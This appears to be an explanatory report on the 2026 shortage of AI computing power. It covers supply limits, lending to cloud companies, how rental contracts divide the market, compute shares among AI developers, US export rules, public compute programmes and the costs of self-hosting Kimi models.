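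Raw compute gives less reason for optimism. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. The total stock has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI, but if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total must eventually slow to that rate. There are signs that growth in additions has slowed further since 2024, though the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

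### Did lenders cause the shortage?

A rival explanation is that the chips could have been made, but lenders stopped funding new clusters. Clusters are expensive enough to make this plausible. The Information cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. It also called capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck when introducing a panel with executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda.

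In the spring of 2026, TSMC's advanced factories were full, memory was sold out, and data centres were going up faster than the industry could fill them. If a withdrawal of credit had caused the scarcity, operators would have cancelled orders, and chip and memory makers would have had stock to sell. Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had also raised more than $100 billion in debt between them by late April.

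Anthropic is a harder test because it was a young company with far less income than those three. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. Investors committed much of it in early 2026, as rental chips were running out.

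About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors have a claim on the chips, and Broadcom has agreed to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the loans. Broadcom has a reason to take this risk because it benefits from selling more TPUs.

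Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. The guarantee explains only part of that gap, because the unguaranteed lenders are also last in line for repayment. Another $15.2 billion in loans is funding data centres at five sites, where Google offers similar protection if the company renting the buildings stops paying.

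Credit seems to have remained available through the summer. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that Anthropic had raised $71 billion of private credit in two months. This total may overlap with Epoch AI's. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, published in August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) and SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel discussed the opposite danger, that the AI industry would borrow so much by 2030 that it would drive up interest rates and push some countries into a debt crisis.

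Small cloud companies have no backer like Broadcom or Google to guarantee their loans, so they pay more to borrow, if they can borrow at all. Higher memory prices also increased the amount they needed for each server. Lack of credit may well have stopped some of them from building clusters, which would hurt the start-ups that rent from them. But larger companies wanted the memory and packaging that small ones could not buy, so that supply did not go unused. Financing probably affected who owned the new chips in 2026 more than how many the industry produced.

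These loans were agreed by August, so they do not show whether lenders became more cautious in the autumn. But any such change would have come too late to explain why there was no computing power left to rent in February. It would mostly affect clusters planned for later years, because the investors in Anthropic's TPUs had already committed their money and expected to pay out about $24 billion of it by the summer of 2027.

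### When will supply ease?

In November 2026, suppliers were already offering renters discounts on clusters for early 2027. But Epoch AI still described demand as exceeding supply in an overview it updated that month.

Li and Bye's October calculation suggests there could be a glut of computing power by the end of 2027. They estimate that the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier AI agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If AI companies sold only a fifth of that computing power to customers at current prices, they would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. On the recent trend, their revenue would reach only about $1 trillion. Demand would have to grow faster, prices would have to fall, or some of the capacity would go unsold. Li and Bye do not predict which will happen, and they warn that delays in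 building data centres could delay the use of the chips.

If TSMC started a wafer factory in 2026, it would open in 2028 or 2029, based on C.C. Wei's figures. Elon Musk has announced an enormous chip factory, the "Terafab", but The Economist thinks it is unlikely to start production before 2028, and then only at a fraction of the planned scale. The machines it would need are also scarce. Meanwhile, Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028, which would keep demand for parts high.

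The longest forecast concerns memory. In April The Economist reported, without naming a forecaster, that demand for HBM would probably exceed supply until at least the spring of 2029. That could be true even if Li and Bye's glut arrives in 2027, because chip designers would still be competing for memory while AI companies struggled to find enough paying work for the chips they had already installed.

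## Who gets the chips when they are scarce?

Nearly all the AI chips that became available to rent in 2026 went to customers who could commit to paying for years. That commitment often mattered more than the hourly price. A start-up with plenty of cash could offer more per GPU-hour than a large AI developer and still lose the chips, because the cloud company needed a contract it could borrow against.

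### How contract length divides the market

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market into three parts.

| Length of contract | Main customers | What they rent |
|---|---|---|
| Under three months, including on-demand and spot | Anyone who needs chips briefly | Mostly capacity left over from longer contracts |
| Three months to about three years | Start-ups, smaller AI laboratories, large developers that need extra chips | Clusters at negotiated prices |
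| Four to five years | Large AI developers | Clusters of 50 to 100 megawatts or more, about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s |

Large developers like the longest contracts because they get a huge amount of compute at once and can influence the cluster's design. Neoclouds like them because one deal replaces dozens of smaller ones. Often a hyperscaler signs the contract with the neocloud, resells the compute to an AI developer, and earns a share of the revenue for backing the deal with its good credit.

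By the spring of 2026, neoclouds could choose among customers in the middle group, ask for more money in advance, and set start and end dates to suit their own plans.

### Why lenders prefer long contracts

A neocloud typically borrows 70% to 80% of the cost of its chips. The chips alone are poor security for the loan because they lose value as newer ones arrive every year or two, so lenders usually rely on customers' contracts to pay for using them. Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026) compares this to a loan on a fully rented apartment building, where the bank relies on the rent and treats the building as a backup. If a reliable customer has agreed to pay for five years whether or not it uses the chips, the lender hardly needs to predict what a GPU-hour will cost in 2029.

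The interest rate therefore depends heavily on who the customer is. In March 2026 the neocloud CoreWeave arranged an $8.5 billion loan against a contract with Meta. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) puts the rate on the fixed part of that loan at 5.9%, less than one percentage point above the yield on Meta's own bonds. CoreWeave's bonds, which have no such contract behind them, yielded about 10%. In the paper's model, raising borrowing costs from 5.6% to 10% cuts a neocloud's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

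Lenders do not treat even the best-known AI developers as equally safe. One of CoreWeave's older loans advances 90% against one class of customer contract and 75% against another. According to reports cited in *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the customers are Microsoft and OpenAI. A start-up that may run out of money within two years has far less to offer a lender than OpenAI does.

Lenders have made some exceptions. In August CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years against contracts that average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). CoreWeave will have to renew those contracts or find new customers before it has repaid the loan. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) adds that CoreWeave had to guarantee the loan itself, and that the loan covered only 70%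 of the cost of the chips.

By October, Elon Musk was claiming that lenders had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) treats this as confirmation that credit now depends on such income. But Musk's SpaceX competes with the neoclouds for tenants, and one neocloud, Lambda, had closed a $1 billion loan at 6.78% on 1 October. That loan was backed by contracts with two customers that had strong credit ratings, so it is better evidence that a neocloud could still borrow on a strong customer's credit than that it could borrow on its own. Borrowing also seems to have become more expensive for the strongest deals, since CoreWeave expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next loan of this kind.

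These lending habits help explain why the market for contracts under three years almost stopped for most of 2026. In July, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers suffered most, because they would rather go without chips than commit for more than a year. Lack of compute held them back, but a lower price would not have solved the problem, because they needed someone else to take the risk that rents would fall.

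SpaceX was an exception, since Parekh reports that either side can end its leases on 90 days' notice. But the largest tenants on those terms were Anthropic and Google, so large developers were taking most of the long contracts and also competing for the capacity that smaller customers might have used.

### Who uses the world's AI compute?

A few AI developers dominate the market for long contracts, but they probably did not use most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of it, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

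OpenAI's computing power is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI converted this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the chips OpenAI was probably using. The world total is less certain because it depends on how long new chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

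Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated the figures for the five developers in September. The last two columns of the table show these figures divided by each of the two possible world totals.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | 15% |
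| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceX's AI business | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | – | 38% | 51% |

The five could have passed half of the total if installation was slow. The figures for Google and Meta are the least reliable because the two companies, which own about a third of the world's AI compute, also use it to choose advertisements and videos, and Google rents much of its share to cloud customers. Epoch AI first guessed that each company's frontier laboratory used roughly half of the company's compute.

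The rest of the world's compute probably runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and scientific software. Some of it runs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on other companies' cloud services. Epoch AI thinks this could raise the leaders' share by up to five percentage points.

A chip that OpenAI rents can still serve the public. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development and the other half to serve its roughly one billion users. When it outbids a start-up for a cluster, the start-up loses a chance to run its own model, but some of OpenAI's users may get higher usage limits. Concentration of chips is therefore worse for people who need to train or run their own models than for people who only need to use one.

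### How quickly could the leaders' share grow?

Epoch AI uses Anthropic and OpenAI, which together hold 20% of the world's compute, to illustrate how fast this could change. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year (4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33).

The developers hold 27% of the chips after one year and 36% after two. They reach 40% after 2.4 years (the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 4/3) and would have about 80% in just under five years. The trend can't continue much longer than that, because their share can't exceed 100%. Either the developers' growth slows to the world's rate or the whole industry grows faster.

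The result is sensitive to small changes in the growth rates. If the world's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the average rate since 2022 according to Epoch AI, the two developers need 3.6 years to double their share. If their compute also grows only 3.3-fold a year, their share stays the same.

Figures from late 2026 suggest that Anthropic is gaining compute faster than OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. In 2023 Anthropic spent $433 million, less than a twentieth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026. But spending is an imperfect measure of how many chips a company gets. A dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing power each year, but rents rose sharply in 2026, so some of the extra spending went to higher prices for the same chips.

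Anthropic's contracts are a better indication of its plans. The company has promised at least $276 billion to three cloud companies: $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, nearly twice its annualized compute spending in the third quarter.

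Anthropic owns very little of this equipment. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first six months of 2026. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by the end of June it had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. Other companies will finance and build the leased capacity, and smaller customers will mostly be unable to rent it.

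The cluster of 50,000 H200s that Anthropic decided to give back in November is too small to change this conclusion much. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the cluster equals about 4% of the computing power Anthropic was using a year earlier.

### Start-ups and small laboratories

Start-ups usually raise money in rounds, so they want a large cluster for a short time to produce results and raise the next round. Nishball and colleagues report that in mid-2026 such companies had to accept larger prepayments and longer contracts than they wanted, fewer chips than they needed, sometimes a different type of chip, and start dates far in the future.

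They also paid more per hour. The analysts' July model uses $6.75 per GPU-hour for the first year of a GB300 rented on one-year contracts, compared with about $4.00 on a six-year contract. The analysts expect the one-year price to fall as better chips arrive, so someone who renewed every year for six years might pay only slightly more than $4.00 on average. But a start-up that needs chips now has to pay the first-year price, which is the highest.

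Minimum orders added to the cost. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that some of the largest neoclouds no longer rented out single servers, which usually hold eight chips. A small laboratory that needed one server had to go to another provider or rent more than it could use.

Prepayments could be harder to meet than the hourly price. To secure chips, some start-ups and smaller laboratories were signing contracts of more than four years and paying over 20% in advance, which had been unusual for contracts of that length. Some providers of one-year rentals asked for as much as 100%. At $6.75 per chip-hour, renting a rack of 72 GB300s for a year costs about $4.3 million, so a start-up would owe about $850,000 in advance with a 20% prepayment and the whole amount with a full one. If a prepayment is large enough to pay for the hardware, the customer has in effect financed a cluster that the neocloud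 owns.

These reports all come from SemiAnalysis. They are consistent with the size of the discounts for long contracts, but they do not show how many start-ups failed to find chips.

Nvidia has tried to bring back shorter contracts by guaranteeing a minimum income to neoclouds that offer them. Suppose a neocloud charges $6.75 an hour in the first year and Nvidia has guaranteed $3.68. The neocloud keeps the first $3.68. If Nvidia's share of the remaining $3.07 is 40%, Nvidia takes $1.23 and the neocloud keeps $5.52 in total. If no customer rents the chips, Nvidia pays the neocloud $3.68. Because of this guarantee, the lender can rely on Nvidia's credit rating instead of a hyperscaler's.

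The guarantee benefits Nvidia because its biggest customers are designing their own chips, and it wants more buyers who are not. In the analysts' model, a neocloud that rents out a cluster year by year earns an annual return of 25.4% with the guarantee and 40.7% without, but most neoclouds could not borrow enough to build the cluster without the guarantee.

The first announced deals included up to 40,000 GB300s for SharonAI in Australia and a 360-megawatt cluster for Firmus in Indonesia. 华尔街见闻 names both companies among the partners in Nvidia's 600-megawatt programme, which has room for nearly 290,000 GB300s. But Cape Fear Advisors lists a $3.1 billion loan for another partner, ZanKore, as still pending because the terms of Nvidia's guarantee had not been finalised.

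### Universities

Universities have the added problem that research grants are small and rarely last as long as a cluster contract. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about the chips they could use. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power three out of five or lower, and only about a tenth had access to H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip.

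The same researchers tested how much academics could do with limited hardware. Pythia-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. With better settings, four GPUs could train it in 18 days, using less than half as many GPU-days. A laboratory willing to wait can therefore do more than people often assume, but better settings cannot make up the difference between Pythia-1B and Kimi K3, which has 2,800 times as many parameters.

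A survey of 50 people is too small to measure the shortage precisely, and researchers who feel short of compute may have been more likely to answer. For *The Main Resource is the Human*, Musser and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and industry, who tended to see skilled people as a greater limit on their work than compute. Both findings can be true, because many researchers choose projects that fit the chips they have and so may not report compute as a limit, even if they have too little to study a trillion-parameter model.

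Both surveys also predate 2026 rental prices. Kimi K3 requires eight B300s. A laboratory could rent them for a few days to run a planned experiment, but renting them for a year at November prices would cost about $760,000.

### Countries and export controls

Chips are also unevenly distributed among countries. Countries outside the United States and China have together received less than a fifth of the AI compute added since 2022.

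China has money, engineers and demand, but the United States has restricted its access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chinese companies have made chips at home, smuggled in foreign ones, and rented Nvidia chips in other countries. Domestic chips have not closed the gap with the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses its own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

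A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts renting compute abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

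The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the values it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, whether in a single data centre or in several that work together as one. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips abroad to run a large model for a modest number of users, but not enough to train a frontier model.

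Data centres that already provided more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Operators are already looking for other tenants for some of that capacity. SemiAnalysis connects about 300 megawatts with the rule, which could power about 144,000 GB300s. The rule doesn't add any chips, so any capacity other renters gain must come from Chinese companies. People outside China may lose out too, because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, and Moonshot was already short of the chips it needed to serve Kimi K3.

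The same rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the department fears they will end up in China. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. Firmus's cluster in Indonesia may also need a licence, in which case the rule would slow a project that an American chip company is supporting to make compute easier to rent.

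The rule also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Most countries thus avoided stricter controls, though the government had not been enforcing them. The new terms may change, since the department is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the rule, had not written it: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

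### How much do public programmes help?

Several governments provide chips to people who can't get them in the rental market. Their announcements tend to give total budgets and planned capacity, which is usually far more than researchers and start-ups can already use.

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers free time on public supercomputers if their applications succeed. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each containing one chip of the H100's generation. This was a large improvement for British universities, but the machine had about 0.3% of the compute that OpenAI was using by the end of that year, and many research groups have to share it. The government plans to expand the programme's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

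By late 2025, the European Union had selected 19 AI factories, centres that offer supercomputer time and technical help, with free access for start-ups and small companies doing research. Europe's largest public machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, but AI companies share it with climate scientists, physicists and others. Even with the whole machine to itself, a company would have only about as many chips as OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022, though they would be faster.

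In the United States, a government task force proposed in January 2023 spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. A much smaller pilot began a year later, using existing government computers and donated cloud credits and services from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. By the autumn of 2025, it had supported about 600 research projects at no charge to the researchers. The count does not measure how much compute they obtained, because a project can receive from a few hours on one chip to months on many.

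India's programme gives start-ups the most direct help. The government pays private cloud companies part of the cost of each GPU-hour, and by late 2025 the programme covered more than 38,000 chips, at an average price to users of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 cents) an hour. One-year contracts for an H100 elsewhere cost between $1.45 and $1.95 an hour at the time, although India's average includes some cheaper chips. The largest early award gave 4,096 H100s for six months to Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that builds models for Indian languages. Used continuously, they would provide about 18 million GPU-hours, worth around $30 million at the market price. That is enough to train a serious national model, though not one at the frontier, and other applicants have to wait for those chips unless the government finds more.

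## What does it take to run a frontier-level model yourself?

Anyone can download Kimi K2.6, the one-trillion-parameter model that preceded Kimi K3. Running it privately takes about half a terabyte of fast memory, and a single user renting the hardware at late-November 2026 prices would pay about $600 per million tokens generated. Moonshot AI's hosted service charged $4 per million in May, mostly because many users share its chips.

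### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At four bits per parameter, K2.6's weights take 1 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 gigabytes (GB). At sixteen bits, a common format in training, they would take 2,000 GB.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula gives. For Kimi K3, the formula gives 1,400 GB, but Hyperstack measured the download at 1,561 GB. The file is larger because Moonshot AI keeps the attention layers and several other parts of the model in more than four bits, and each group of 32 four-bit weights needs an extra number to set its scale. When choosing a machine, it is therefore safer to allow at least a tenth more than the formula gives.

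Each conversation also needs memory for the intermediate results that the model keeps as it processes text. Engineers call this the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it contains. Its size for one conversation is the amount of numbers stored per token in each layer, times the number of layers, times the bytes per number, times the number of tokens.

Epoch AI calculates that K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes of memory for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, or roughly 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a coding session of 128,000 tokens would take about 4.5 GB. One such session adds little to the 500 GB of weights, but a hundred simultaneous sessions would need nearly as much memory as the weights.

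Kimi K3 needs less memory for long texts because 69 of its 93 layers keep a summary of fixed size instead of a cache that grows with the text. Operators lose some of this saving because they store copies of the summary from several points in the text, which lets them reuse work when an agent sends the same long text again with a few lines added. The vLLM team gives the example of one copy every 32,000 tokens.

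### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits allow only sixteen values, but the scaling number adapts those values to each group of weights. Developers can also round the weights during training, so the model learns to work with the rounding errors. Moonshot AI trained K3 this way from the start of supervised fine-tuning, the stage when a model learns from examples of good answers.

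The choice between good four-bit formats seems to have little effect on test scores. *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4*, the page for a converted version of Moonshot AI's model, compares the original four-bit format with one designed for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The scores differ by about one percentage point on one test and 0.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Each format scores higher on one of the two tests, and both differences are close to the margins of error.

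That comparison can't show how much quality K2.6 would gain from sixteen-bit weights. The answer makes no practical difference to most users, because they get the four-bit version that Moonshot AI publishes.

Going below four bits is riskier because rounding errors grow. The developer ubergarm offers a roughly two-bit version for home machines in *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*. Two bits would halve the weights to about 250 GB, though the real file is larger because such formats also store scaling numbers. Two bits also allow only four values per weight, which makes the rounding errors much bigger. K2.6's published scores may not apply to such a version, so users would need to test it on their own work.

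### Using only part of the model at a time

K2.6 and K3 are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their weights sit in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. K2.6 uses 8 of its 384 experts for each token, so each token uses about 32 billion of the model's trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts, or about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

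This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but every expert still has to be in memory because the next token may need different ones. A private user will find memory the hardest part to afford.

It is hard to say how much the design reduces quality. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open model that uses 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters for each token. In its developers' tests, it came first or second among open-weight models on most coding and agent benchmarks, although all but one of the others used more parameters per token. It did worse on research-level science, and it scored far below Inkling, a much larger open model, on factual accuracy. Smaller models may have less room for facts. But the models also differ in their training data and methods, so these scores don't isolate the effect of using fewer parameters.

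At four bits, a model of that size would need about 190 GB, well under half as much as K2.6, and might fit on a single B300. For someone who mainly wants a private coding agent, a smaller model like this probably improves access more than any likely fall in rental prices would.

### Why one user wastes most of a chip

For a single user, memory speed is a much tighter limit than arithmetic, because the chips read the weights again for every token. Epoch AI models a rack of 72 GB200s that can read 576 terabytes a second. At that speed, reading all 500 GB of K2.6 takes just under a millisecond. The arithmetic for one user's token takes less than a thousandth as long, so the processors would be idle nearly all the time.

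Other people's requests can fill the waiting time until the arithmetic takes as long as reading from memory. For short requests, this happens at the roughly 870 users per rack mentioned earlier. For inputs of 25,000 tokens, it happens at about 130, because long texts need much more arithmetic per user.

A mixture-of-experts model somewhat reduces the load for a lone user because the chips need to read only the experts chosen for each token, about 16 GB for K2.6. In theory, eight B200s could read that much about 4,000 times a second. In practice they are far slower, because they also have to exchange results and start thousands of small operations. When Epoch AI fitted its performance model to real tests, it found a fixed delay of about five milliseconds per token. That delay alone would limit one stream of text to 200 tokens per second, so a private user can't make up for the absence of other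 users just by generating text faster.

### What a million tokens costs

In late November, EconoTimes put the rental price of a B200 at $9.52 an hour. If each chip in a 72-chip GB200 rack costs the same, the rack rents for $685 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that the rack generates 400,000 output tokens per second, or 1.44 billion an hour, so a million output tokens cost about $0.48.

Eight B200s rent for about $76 an hour. One person using them at 35 tokens per second, about the slowest speed that feels acceptable, gets 126,000 tokens in that hour. At that rate, a million tokens cost $604, almost 1,300 times as much as on the full rack.

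Epoch AI's estimate for the rack is probably too high, since it was modelled from tests on much smaller systems. SemiAnalysis has since measured about 8,980 tokens per second per chip on GB200 racks when each user gets 64 tokens per second. That total includes the tokens the model reads, and the test used 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. A rack would therefore write about 72,000 tokens per second, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate. Part of the difference arises because each user gets tokens faster in SemiAnalysis's test than in Epoch AI's estimate.

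The table applies the same $9.52 rent to each case.

| How the chips are used | Output tokens per second per chip | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One user at 35 tokens per second, eight B200s | 4.4 | $604 |
| One user at 141 tokens per second, eight B200s | 18 | $150 |
| Many users at 64 tokens per second, B200s (measured) | 417 | $6.34 |
| Many users at 64 tokens per second, GB200 rack (measured) | 998 | $2.65 |
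| Many users, GB200 rack (Epoch AI's model) | 5,556 | $0.48 |

The second row shows a user who wants faster answers. SemiAnalysis found that B200s set up for speed can give about two users 141 tokens per second each. If one person uses all of that speed, the cost falls to $150 per million tokens, still far above Moonshot AI's price of $4. The comparison slightly favors the API, which charges separately for input, while the table's costs already include it. However, only a very large input bill would close the gap.

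The cost per token depends more on how many users share the chips than on the hourly price of the chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a large cloud company pays $1.73 an hour to own and run a B200. Spheron's *NVIDIA B200 Price 2026* (2026) found Amazon charging $14.24 an hour in June, about eight times as much. Filling the same B200s with users, rather than serving one, cuts the cost per token by a factor of 95, or 24 if the lone user runs at the higher speed.

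If rents halved, the person in the first row would still pay about $300 per million tokens, 75 times Moonshot AI's price. Cheap chips alone would not make private use of a trillion-parameter model sensible for a household, but they would matter much more to a hosting company. A company that rented B200s at $9.52 would spend $6.34 to generate a million tokens, so it could not make a profit at Moonshot AI's $4 price unless its charges for input made up the difference. Moonshot AI set that price when B200s were much cheaper to rent. High rents therefore affect most people through the prices that hosting companies charge.

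An institution can share one set of chips among its own staff. At the measured rate, eight B200s could serve around 50 people at once, which may be enough for several hundred staff, since few of them would be waiting for an answer at the same time. The cost per token would be close to the hosted price on busy days and much higher at night, when few people use the chips but they still cost $76 an hour.

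### Faster answers and several agents

Faster output costs more per token even when users share the chips, because fewer users can share each reading of the model's weights. In the SemiAnalysis tests, raising each user's speed from 64 to 141 tokens per second multiplied the cost per token by six on B200s and by twelve on GB200 racks.

Speculative decoding makes better use of a lightly loaded machine. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the vLLM team tested this with Kimi K3 on sixteen GB300s, generation speed for one user rose from 118 to 370 tokens per second. The large model accepted more of the predicted tokens in coding, where the next token is often predictable, than in creative writing.

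If a GB300 rents for the same as a B300, those sixteen chips cost about $174 an hour. The faster speed cuts the cost of a million output tokens from $409 to $130. Moonshot AI charges $15 for a million K3 output tokens, so a lone user with excellent software still pays nearly nine times as much.

The comparison changes for someone who runs several agents at once. In *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on one server with eight B300s. In a typical turn, the model received 142,000 tokens and wrote only 444 before calling a tool or returning a result. Total output rose until about eight sessions were running. Beyond that, the KV cache ran out of space, and the server had to reprocess long texts it had already read. The share of text it could reuse dropped below 10%, when 95% should have been possible.

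Most of the hosted bill for this kind of work is for input. Moonshot AI charges $3 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million tokens already in its cache. If 95% of the input is cached, a typical turn costs about seven cents, including less than one cent for output.

Eight B300s rent for $87 an hour, enough to buy about 1,270 such turns from Moonshot AI. To match that on a private server, each of eight agents would have to finish a turn every 23 seconds. At 35 tokens per second, writing 444 tokens takes 13 seconds, which leaves ten seconds for reading new text and running tools. This calculation is rough because it treats typical turns as average ones. Still, a developer who shares the chips among eight agents and keeps them busy all day might roughly break even. If the agents sit idle for half the rental period, the private server costs twice as much as the API.

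### What fits on which machine

| Machine | Fast memory | What fits at four bits | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPU (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 32 GB | About 50 billion parameters | Under $2,500 in August 2025 |
| Workstation GPU (RTX PRO 6000) | 96 GB | About 150 billion | Rents for about $1.46 an hour |
| Large-memory desktop chip (Nvidia GB10) | 119 GB | About 200 billion | Rents for about $0.37 an hour |
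| Server with eight B200s | About 1,490 GB | Kimi K2.6, but not Kimi K3 | $450,000–$550,000, or $76 an hour |
| Server with eight B300s | About 2,300 GB | Kimi K3, with limited room for users | $87 an hour |
| Rack with 72 GB200s | 13,400 GB | Kimi K3, with room for many users | About $685 an hour |

The parameter counts leave some memory free for conversations. The gaming GPU's price comes from Epoch AI, and the rents for the next two machines come from typical listings that overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* collected in mid-November. In 2026, Thunder Compute estimated the B200 server's price from resellers' quotes. The company rents out chips and recommends renting over buying, so it has a reason to make ownership look expensive.

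A gaming GPU or a desktop can run useful models at home, though not K2.6 at its normal precision. The RTX 5090 GPU reads its memory at about 1.8 terabytes a second, so it could in theory generate about 110 tokens a second with a 32-billion-parameter model at four bits (16 GB). The GB10 desktop has almost four times as much memory but reads it at only about 270 GB a second, which would limit the same model to 17 tokens a second. The desktop is therefore best suited to mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of memory but read only a small part of it for each token.

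A hobbyist can run K2.6 on a home computer by compressing it to about two bits per weight and keeping most of the weights in ordinary memory. The computer would need at least 256 GB of memory, many times what most home computers have. Generating each token would require reading about 8 GB of weights, and desktop memory can be read at perhaps 90 GB per second, so the model could generate at most about eleven tokens per second. That is slow for a model that often generates long reasoning before it answers, but it may be good enough for someone who cares more about privacy than speed.

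Buying a server can be cheaper than renting one. Compared with renting at $76 an hour, a $500,000 server with eight B200s pays for itself after about nine months of continuous use, not including electricity, cooling and staff. But for a single user, owning a server is still expensive per token. If one person draws 35 tokens per second nonstop for five years, the purchase price alone comes to about $90 per million tokens. At two hours of use a day, it comes to over $1,000.

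The server may also be too small for the next model. Someone who bought eight B200s for K2.6 in the spring of 2026 could not have run K3 on them in July, because K3's weights are larger than the server's memory. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100s, but Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for regular service. Renting 64 B300s at November's price costs about half a million dollars a month.

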